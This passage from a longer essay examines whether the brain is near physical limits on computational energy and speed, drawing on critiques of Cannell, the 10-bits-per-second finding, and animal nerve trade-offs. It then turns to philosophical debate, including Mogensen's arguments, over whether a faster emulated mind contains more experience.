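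### What the critics dispute

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes the first three steps. Representing a bit reliably does take more energy, but a computer can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only about 0.02 electronvolts must become heat. Multiplication does not have to be analogue, and the minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 by Cannell's method. Finally, there is no minimum energy for moving a bit, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy.

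How efficient the brain looks depends mostly on which minimum one uses. If 10^14 synapses each handle one signal every two seconds, the brain performs 5 × 10^13 multiplications per second. These would need 0.05 watts at 6,000 electronvolts each, but less than 3 millionths of a watt at 0.32. A brain using 20 watts exceeds the first figure by a factor of 400 and the second by nearly 8 million. (Cannell's own total for synapses is higher because he assumes more operations per second, and he adds the wiring.)

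Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which do not recover their energy, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. He also doubted that reversible computers would ever be practical, because almost nobody was working on them. Vaire's reversible test chip has since weakened that objection a little.

The tile model of wires has more serious problems, even for conventional electronics. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* collects the best entries from a contest to check Cannell's claims. One winner, Steven Byrnes, considers a wire 100 micrometres long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. The voltage rises along the whole wire at once, so no tile copies a bit from its neighbour, and the Landauer limit for copying does not apply. Another contributor, spxtr, calculates that a 100-metre coaxial cable can carry a signal using about 0.05 femtojoules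 per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure.

The coaxial cable example shows that Cannell's figure is not a law of physics. It does not show that a brain could be wired to use so little energy, because a coaxial cable is far too thick to connect neurons or transistors. According to spxtr, wires on chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre because of engineering constraints. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, later judged the tile model "likely invalid" but still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

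A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* raises a simpler objection. Each signal at a synapse involves about 10,000 transmitter molecules and thousands of ions, and the cell has to pump or carry all of them back. The commenter doubts that such a process could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the thermodynamic limit. Cannell answers that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit, because it also stores a connection strength, multiplies by it and adjusts it during learning, and that precision requires many particles. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel also thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the Landauer limit, and notes that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

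Ma and Guo (2026) go much further than Cannell. In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, they calculate that the brain uses only 1.26 times its Landauer limit. They model groups of neurons as spheres and count the repeating patterns of activity each sphere can produce. From this they estimate that a brain can store 7.48 × 10^18 bytes and perform 6.24 × 10^18 arithmetic operations per second.

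The accuracy of such an efficiency figure depends on the estimate of how much the brain computes. Ma and Guo's storage figure is 150,000 times the 50 terabytes obtained by assuming 5 bits for each of 10^14 synapses. Their comparison of a sphere with ordinary binary memory also assumes that differences in spike timing carry information down to the Planck time. In the examples neuroscientists usually cite, neurons are precise to about a millisecond at best, so the rest of the brain could not tell most of those spike-timing patterns apart.

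### Energy efficiency is not speed

Even if Cannell is right about energy, his own figures show that a brain could run faster with more power. He estimates that running a thousand times faster would take ten kilowatts, about the power of a single rack in a data centre. One reader of *Brain Efficiency* compares brains to birds, which fly very efficiently per calorie but are slower than an aeroplane with plenty of fuel.

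Cooling is not an absolute barrier either. Cannell calculates that a brain-sized machine running at a gigahertz would become hotter than the surface of the Sun, assuming it loses its 10 megawatts of heat by radiation. Another reader points out that pumped water can carry heat to a much larger surface. About 24 litres per second, warming by 100 degrees, would remove 10 megawatts. Getting that much water through fine channels would be a difficult engineering problem.

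Cannell has a better objection to adding more chips. He estimates that holding one brain-sized network would take about 1,000 graphics processors from 2021. Together they could run 1,000 copies of the network at the brain's speed, but not one copy a thousand times faster, because each processor spends most of its time moving data. This limit applies to a particular kind of chip, and hardware that keeps memory and computation together would avoid much of it.

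Animals cannot increase their energy supply as easily as data centres can. The human brain runs on about 20 watts (Wang 2026, *How does the brain do more with less energy?*). If its energy use rose in proportion to its speed, a brain ten times faster would need 200 watts, or about 4,100 kilocalories a day. That is more than most people eat, and the rest of the body needs energy too. A brain a thousand times faster would need as much food as hundreds of people.

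A brain made faster by leakier membranes and more pumps would probably use the extra energy even at rest, although its owner might need the speed for only a few seconds a day. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues concluded that demanding mental tasks use only about 5% more energy than resting brain activity.

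Selection is also limited to materials that cells can make, and no known animal grows copper wires or transistors. Evolution builds on what already exists, and each intermediate form has to survive and reproduce. A partly formed transistor would not have helped an early animal do either. A population can therefore reach the best design possible with ion channels and still be far from what physics allows.

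Slow components may even have shaped how brains think. Another reader of *Brain Efficiency* suggests that an image-recognition method that needed 1,000 steps in a row would be useless to an animal, however few operations it took overall, because neurons could not finish it in time. Brains instead use many neurons in parallel and few steps in sequence. This design copes well with slow components, but it is no evidence that the components could not be faster.

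### Where animals pay for speed

A faster brain is worth having only if the body can use the time saved. Suppose an animal takes 150 milliseconds to react to a threat, 100 for the brain and 50 for the muscles and limbs. With a brain a million times faster, it would still take about 50 milliseconds to react. Doubling the brain's speed would save 50 milliseconds, and each further doubling would save half as much as the last.

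The human body reacts faster where a quick response matters. When an object starts to slip from a person's fingers, the grip tightens after about 74 milliseconds (*Neuro Inspired Robotics*, 2026), before the person is aware of the slip. The fastest corrections based on vision take about 100 milliseconds, and a deliberate response takes 150 or more. Only three neurons connect a fingertip to the part of the cortex that handles touch, which reduces the delay at synapses.

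Fibre types differ in the same way. The fibres that control muscles and report their position are thick and well insulated, and the fastest carry signals at up to about 120 metres per second. Those for dull pain are thin and bare, and carry signals at about one metre per second. Someone who stubs a toe therefore feels the contact almost at once and the ache a second or so later. Since speeds within one body differ a hundredfold, not all nerves can be as fast as physics allows.

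Other species show similar trade-offs. Squid have no myelin, but the signals that trigger their escape jet travel at over 20 metres per second along a bare fibre up to about a millimetre thick. Only a few of a squid's fibres are close to that thick. Many flies can see a light flickering more than 200 times per second, whereas people see a steady glow above about 60. Large primate brains, by contrast, have evolved with longer delays between the hemispheres, since thicker fibres would take up too much space.

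These comparisons support the view that evolution balances the benefits of neural speed against the energy and space it requires. Faster fibres could speed up some long connections in the cortex by a factor of about 20, but only in a much larger brain that used much more energy. Nothing in the animal kingdom suggests that cells could provide a millionfold speedup.

### Ten bits per second

Human behaviour is slow even compared with neurons. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collect nearly a century of measurements and conclude that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits per second. Human senses take in about 10^9 bits per second, a hundred million times as much.

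Measuring the information rate of behaviour requires a task that defines which differences between actions matter. A typist copying a manuscript has to press the right keys, but it doesn't matter whether a key stays down for 91 or 92 milliseconds. The information in the task-relevant actions is their entropy, −Σ *p*_i log₂ *p*_i, where *p*_i is the probability of action *i*, minus any entropy added by errors. Dividing this by the time taken gives the rate in bits per second.

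An expert types 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. A champion studied a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. He had hardly begun to use his hands while he studied the cube, so their speed did not limit this rate.

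| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The figure for the senses comes from the eye. Each of the 6 million cone cells in one eye can signal about 100 distinguishable levels and change about 20 times per second. Under ideal conditions, this gives a capacity of 270 bits per second per cell and 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second for the eye. The million nerve fibres that carry signals out of the eye have a capacity of only about 10^8 bits per second.

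Zheng and Meister suggest that the gap arises because people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Even a chess grandmaster considers possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister suggest that thought inherited this restriction from simple animals that had to steer towards food, since a body can move in only one direction at once, but they acknowledge that nobody has identified the circuits that impose it. Noise in neurons does not explain the gap. A typical spike carries about two bits, so they estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about as much information as the whole person's behaviour.

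### How much the low rate leaves out

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk. Including them would give a far higher rate, though Sauerbrei accepts that little information flows in conscious tasks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) also interprets the estimate as the rate at which a person determines the outcome of a task, and notes that much of the complexity of behaviour may come from the body and lower-level control.

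Zheng and Meister anticipate part of this objection, the possibility that the brain stores large amounts of visual information without the person noticing. They consider kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex adapted to the missing orientations. Even a complete adaptation would represent only about two bits, because it narrows the range of likely angles from 180 degrees to 40. This answers a claim about learning from the statistics of images, but not Sauerbrei's point about movement, which requires fresh corrections to many muscles every second.

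The numbers are also uncertain. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the 10-bit figure contested and cites an older estimate of about 40 bits per second for conscious processing. It also puts the retina's output at about 10^7 bits per second. Those two figures give a gap of a factor of 250,000 instead of 100 million, which is still very large.

None of these rates is a physical limit on thought. A mind running 1,000 times faster would perform the same tasks at 10,000 bits per second, provided its surroundings kept up. The finding weakens one argument for a maximum speed, since brains evidently have far more signalling capacity than behaviour uses. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, quoted in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, thinks the limit on conscious thought probably results from evolutionary history. Zheng and Meister suggest that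 human ancestors lived in an environment slow enough for 10 bits per second to be sufficient.

The brain's apparently unused capacity may not be spare, because the billions of neurons behind each decision may be doing work that task-based measurements don't capture, such as keeping many possible actions ready. If so, brains could be close to the best design for flexible behaviour with slow neurons, but they would still be far slower than faster components would allow.

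### What a brain at its maximum would look like

The long history of natural selection is fairly good evidence that no small genetic change could make the human brain much faster without unacceptable drawbacks. But it is poor evidence about how fast machines made of other materials and supplied with more power could run, which is better judged by comparing neurons directly with faster components.

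Human brains fail every test for running at a physical maximum that anyone can currently apply. In a brain at that maximum, signals would move at nearly the speed of light, or steps would take about as long as the quantum speed limit requires for the energy involved. Warming the brain, feeding it more or thickening its fibres would not speed it up. Species with different diets and prey would all think at the same top speed, and so would creatures that had evolved from entirely different materials.

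The conclusion about minds could still be wrong even if the comparison of components is right, because nobody has yet emulated a human brain and nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. If it had to follow every atom, molecular hardware would run it slower than the original, and living tissue might be close to the fastest way to run a human mind. The millisecond precision of spikes and the brain's tolerance of constant molecular noise make it unlikely that an emulation would need that much detail, but only a working emulation that ran faster than a person would settle the matter.

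## Whether a faster simulation contains as much experience

The molecular machine in the worked estimate could run an emulation through an 80-year life in 25 seconds. Every thought and sensation would occur in the same order as in the original brain. Philosophers disagree about whether those 25 seconds would contain 80 years' worth of pleasure and pain or only 25 seconds' worth.

### Two ways to measure a pain

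A natural way to measure an episode of pain is to add up its intensity over time. If *E*(*t*) is the intensity at time *t* on an ordinary clock, the total is ∫*E*(*t*)d*t*. To count in subjective time, one multiplies the intensity at each moment by the speed-up factor *S*(*t*), which gives ∫*E*(*t*)*S*(*t*)d*t*. The two measures differ whenever *S* is not 1. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, defends a formula of the second kind.

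| Case | Counted in subjective time | Counted in clock time |
|---|---|---|
| The same hour of pain, run twice as fast | unchanged | halved |
| An hour of pain by the clock, at double speed | doubled | unchanged |

Bostrom and Yudkowsky formulate a "Principle of Subjective Rate of Time," under which subjective duration is what counts when the duration of an experience matters in itself. They do not argue for the principle, but they illustrate its consequences with an upload that runs 1,000 times faster than a human and is sentenced to four years in prison. If the sentence is measured by the clock, the upload serves 4,000 subjective years. If it is measured in subjective time, the upload is free after 35 hours. They also distinguish subjective time from a person's impression of time. A stimulant can make an hour seem long, but it probably does not speed up the brain's basic computations much.

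### Why speed might make no difference

Suppose two identical brains go through the same physical events, but in one every signal travels twice as fast and every gap between firings is half as long. Both suffer the same burn, have the same thoughts about it and recover at the same point in the sequence. A participant in an online discussion argued that any plausible theory of consciousness should assign the two pains the same value.

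Pablo Stafforini took the same position in 2012, in the forum thread that Tomasik started. He suggested that only the computation matters and that a faster run therefore contains the same amount of pain in less time. Tomasik agreed that if an algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, those steps count equally at any speed.

A defender of this view, however, has to count events in the mind itself, such as the firing of neurons, rather than steps of the program. The worked estimate advanced the brain by one simulated millisecond at a time. A program that advanced it by a tenth of a millisecond would need ten times as many steps to simulate the same headache, with the same neurons firing, and it would be odd if the extra steps made the headache ten times worse.

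*The Subject in Subjective Time* supports the view with a game from the sitcom *Rick and Morty*. A player puts on a headset in an arcade, lives through decades of someone's life, and wakes up a few minutes later. Another player spends the same few minutes in an ordinary game but wakes up with false memories of those decades. Both remember the same life and, measured by the clock, had the same few minutes of experience, yet the first player seems to have gained or suffered far more. Still, according to the thesis, no single moment of the fast life reveals the difference, because each feels just as it would at normal speed.

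The thesis also compares experience with other brain processes. A brain that runs twice as fast still processes the same amount of a hormone, in half the time. This comparison helps only if pain resembles a quantity the brain works through. If pain is more like a fever, a state the body is in for a while, then pain that lasts half as long could be half as much pain, however fast the cells are working.

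### Mogensen's argument

The most detailed case against counting subjective time is *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen. He argues that feeling longer does not make a pain worse if its intensity and clock duration stay the same. He uses "clock duration" to mean the time on a clock that travels with the sufferer, so relativity does not make it ambiguous.

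Mogensen argues that subjective duration, if it matters, must be part of the experience itself and not just a belief about how long the experience lasted. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes that it lasted five is no better off for the mistake. Mogensen then considers two theories of what part of the experience subjective duration could be.

According to the first theory, time seems slow when thoughts run unusually fast compared with outside events. One driver whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour reported that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Mogensen finds this theory plausible but sees no reason why faster thinking should make pain worse. Faster thoughts might change how intense a pain feels, for example by making the sufferer dread what comes next, but their speed alone seems irrelevant.

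*The Subject in Subjective Time* replies that this intuition comes from imagining racing thoughts. If every thought sped up, including those that make up the perceiving subject, the world would seem to move in slow motion. Mogensen's example does have this gap, because the thoughts speed up while the pain goes on as before. In a faster emulation, the processes that produce the pain speed up too.

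According to the second theory, experience consists of separate frames, like those of a film, and an event feels longer when it takes up more of them. Mogensen cites an experiment in which people watched a stream of lines, some of them shifted slightly to one side. Two opposite shifts within 450 milliseconds of each other cancelled out in what people saw. With three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled out, although the second and third were closer together. This suggests that the brain updates conscious vision in separate batches.

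Mogensen argues that the number of frames cannot be the basic measure of pain, even if experience does come in frames. A mind with continuous experience seems possible, and if its whole period of consciousness counted as a single frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second. He therefore considers two other reasons why more frames would make a pain worse.

1. More frames might reveal peaks that fewer frames average out. Suppose badness is the square of intensity. Two moments at intensities 8 and 2 then have a total badness of 68, while two at the average intensity of 5 have a total of 50. But this gives no reason to think that more frames make a steady pain worse.
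2. There might be unconscious gaps between frames, so that packing the frames closer together fills more of the clock with pain. If each frame lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, closing all the gaps multiplies the pain by 1 + *y*/*x*.

If frames and gaps are equally long, the second explanation can account for at most a doubling of the pain. For it to account for a millionfold increase, people would have to be unconscious for all but a millionth of their waking lives. The explanation also assumes that the frames stay the same length as the gaps shrink. In an emulation that speeds everything up equally, both shrink by the same factor, so pain fills the same share of clock time as before. Mogensen adds that this explanation actually relies on clock time, since the pain gets worse only by filling more of it.

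*The Subject in Subjective Time* credits Michael St. Jules with a way around the ceiling. If frames were instantaneous, they would have no length to add up and one could only count them, so any number could fit into a second. The thesis describes this as unlikely, and the proposal would still face Mogensen's objection about continuous minds.

### The same life at different speeds

Mogensen also considers the argument that many people find most convincing. In it, tiny probes record all the activity in a woman's nervous system from birth to death. After she dies, engineers use the recordings to simulate her life several times, in under an hour on some runs and over decades on others. Each simulated person has the same experiences in the same order and could never tell which run they were in. It seems to follow that all of these lives contain the same amount of pleasure and pain.

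Mogensen asks what "could never tell" means. Comparing two lives moment by moment requires pairing their moments. Pairing them by clock time makes the lives differ, and pairing them by subjective time assumes what the argument is meant to prove. One could instead say that two experiences are indistinguishable if *some* pairing makes every pair of moments indistinguishable.

But Mogensen concludes that two experiences can be indistinguishable in this sense without being equally bad. Suppose a mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second, and another such mind feels the same pain for two. If each time *t* in the first is paired with the time 2*t* in the second, the moments in every pair are indistinguishable, but the two-second pain still seems worse.

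*Subjective Duration* (Lee, 2013) uses a similar pairing to reach a more radical conclusion. Lee starts with the intuition that an hour of pain in a brain running twice as fast would be like two hours of ordinary pain. He then argues that experience consists of short units, and that joining them adds no further felt length. At a constant intensity, five minutes of pain and fifteen match unit by unit, and nothing in the experience makes one longer. Lee accepts this conclusion but warns that it leaves no obvious way to measure an amount of pain, which almost every theory of well-being needs.

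Mogensen's example defeats the argument from indistinguishability, but not the view that events in the mind are what count. If both minds run at the same speed, the two-second pain involves about twice as many neural events as the one-second pain, so it is also worse on this view. The view needs a different defence, and Mogensen considers one based on computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is defined by the order of its states and has no clock. If minds are computations of this kind, the time they take should not matter.

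Mogensen replies that the missing clock is a known limitation of the model. Real experience takes time, so a model without time is incomplete, and we can't infer from the omission that time is unimportant. This is a fair criticism of the inference, but it doesn't show that time affects how much pain there is. When readers pressed him, Mogensen agreed that he had not given a positive argument that it does.

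### Shorter pauses or shorter signals

In the simulation argument, engineers vary the speed by changing the hardware's clock. One reader objected that a faster clock only shortens the wait before the next signals set off, while the signals still travel through the processor at the same speed. If no experience occurs during the wait, shortening it should matter no more than shortening a period of dreamless sleep.

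Suppose signals need 120 picoseconds to pass through the processor's circuits at each step. With a 1-gigahertz clock, each step lasts 1,000 picoseconds, and the circuits are idle for 880 of them. At 5 gigahertz, a step lasts 200 picoseconds and the idle time falls to 80. A simulated life takes the same number of steps at both speeds, so the total time spent signalling is also the same. Even someone who measures pain by how long it lasts in real time could therefore agree that the faster run contains as much pain, if they count only the time spent signalling.

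The objection applies only while there are pauses left to shorten. By the same formula as for the gaps between frames, a faster clock can give a speed-up of at most 1 + 880/120, or about 8.3, here. Any further speed-up requires faster switches or shorter wires, which do shorten the signals. The objection therefore applies to a change of clock speed, but not to most of the difference between a brain and a molecular machine.

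It also assumes that the pauses are free of experience. A computer's memory keeps its contents between steps, and Mogensen mentions that consciousness might similarly hold each content until the next update, as a flat-panel screen holds an image. The pauses would then be part of the experience, and on the clock-time view, shortening them would remove some of it.

### One moment of experience per Planck time

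Another participant in the discussion denied that the same experience can run at different speeds. On this proposal, time consists of ticks one Planck time long, each tick is one moment of experience, and the length of an experience is the number of its moments. Speeding up an experience would then make no more sense than speeding up the sequence of whole numbers, and two minds with the same experiences would have to take the same time over them.

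The proposal allows a looser kind of acceleration, illustrated with a mind that is either unconscious (0) or conscious (1) at each tick.

| Version | States | Total experience |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| Twice as fast, with neighbouring states added together | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Half as fast, with each state repeated | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4 |

The faster version loses nothing because half of the original ticks were empty. If the original had been 1, 1, 1, 1, adding neighbours would have produced two states of 2, which this mind cannot have. The faster version would need either more intense moments or fewer of them. The proposal therefore implies a top speed to which a mind can be accelerated without loss, which it reaches when it has no empty ticks left.

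Mogensen replied that even if time has smallest units, or ticks, they need not match the frames of experience or the steps of a computation. A frame is a psychological unit and could last many ticks. A faster processor would spread the same computation over fewer ticks, so the same experience could run at different speeds. The participant answered that a mind is in some physical state at every tick, and so has a frame at every tick, but that nearly all of these frames are almost empty.

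Apart from the lack of evidence for regular ticks, the numbers support Mogensen. Even on the molecular machine, a simulated millisecond spans about 2 × 10^32 Planck times, and a millisecond in a brain spans 100 million times as many. Neurons do not change noticeably from one tick to the next, and being in a definite physical state is not the same as having an experience. As Lee points out, the stages of a brain process may be too short to produce any experience by themselves, even if the whole process produces one.

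The proposal also doesn't settle how much experience a fast mind has. If every tick counts equally, the molecular machine's millisecond contains a hundred-millionth as much experience as the brain's. That is the clock-time view with a very small unit, and it needs the same defence. If most ticks contain no experience, something else must determine which ones do, presumably the events in the mind. A fast run could then have as many ticks with experience as a slow one, as the sequence view holds. Mogensen's reply is similarly limited. It shows that one experience could take different numbers of ticks, but it doesn't show whether the shorter version is worth less.

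### What a top speed would change

If value scales with subjective time, the maximum speed-up factor limits how much experience one mind can have per second. For a mind in pain and sped up by a factor of 10^8, a one-second delay in stopping the pain would add about 3.2 subjective years of it. Without any physical limit on speed, a machine that completed each step in half the time of the previous one could fit endless suffering into a second.

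If value follows clock time, a second of pain counts as a second at any speed, and the physical limits don't affect how bad it is. *The Subject in Subjective Time* notes that the Planck units or the speed of light might limit how far a mind can be sped up without loss, but neither prevents a mind from being slowed down. The choice between the two measures therefore matters whether or not there is a top speed.

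The same choice affects how people compare animals. Rethink Priorities' *The Subjective Experience of Time* argues that, all else being equal, painful experiences in songbirds and honey bees probably produce more suffering per unit of clock time than those in animals with slower subjective time. Its author, Jason Schukraft, put a 70% probability on morally relevant differences of this kind between animals. Mogensen suggested 10 to 30% in a summary of his own paper for a general audience, but called his view unstable.

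Whether subjective time is the right measure makes only a modest difference for animals. The pied flycatcher, a small bird, can see flicker at up to 146 hertz, about 2.4 times the human limit. The difference could be much larger for emulations, even if subjective time is unlikely to be the right measure. With a 10% chance that it is, a second of pain at a speed-up of 10^8 would have the expected weight of about ten million seconds of human pain. This assumes that the two views measure value on a common scale, which their defenders could dispute.

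### One fast mind or a thousand slower ones

One mind at 1,000 times human speed and 1,000 similar minds at human speed can use the same number of operations per second and produce the same amount of subjective time, like the two data centres compared at the outset. In the earlier notation, that amount is *R*/*W*, whatever the value of *S*. If value follows subjective time and all else is equal, speed therefore adds nothing to the total value.

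The physical equivalence is only approximate. A thousand separate minds need about a thousand times as much memory as one, so the fast mind has an advantage when memory is expensive. The slower minds have an advantage in heat; in adiabatic circuits, for example, the fast mind would use about 1,000 times as much power as all of them together.

Serial depth sets a firmer limit. If no mind can run faster than 10^8 times human speed, a machine with enough operations for 10^10 human-speed minds would have to run at least 100 minds to use its full capacity.

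The two options also distribute experience differently. Over 80 years, the fast mind could live 80,000 subjective years, while each slower mind would live 80. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that extra speed can benefit individuals who already exist. This matters on "person-affecting" views, which judge outcomes by how they affect particular people and may give little or no weight to creating new happy people. Creating many minds with short lives also means more deaths, which makes that option worse if death is bad in itself and not just because it cuts off future experience. If the slower minds are exact copies, another question is whether they are 1,000 people or one person running 1,000 times.

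The equivalence may also fail if well-being consists in getting what one wants. Suppose two people want to marry and to see less suffering in the world, and one of them thinks twice as fast. One participant in the discussion noted that the faster thinker's wishes do not obviously count double. Even a person running a thousand times faster might still have only one set of wishes, rather than the thousand sets that a thousand people would have.

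If value depends on clock time, the 1,000 slower minds would have 1,000 seconds of experience every second, while the fast one would have only one. Slowing the minds further would raise the total, since the same number of operations per second could run a million minds at a thousandth of human speed if the machine had enough memory to hold them. Anyone who wanted to create as much happiness as possible would then run minds as slowly as memory allowed, and anyone simulating a painful episode that had to run to its end would want to run it as fast as physics permits.
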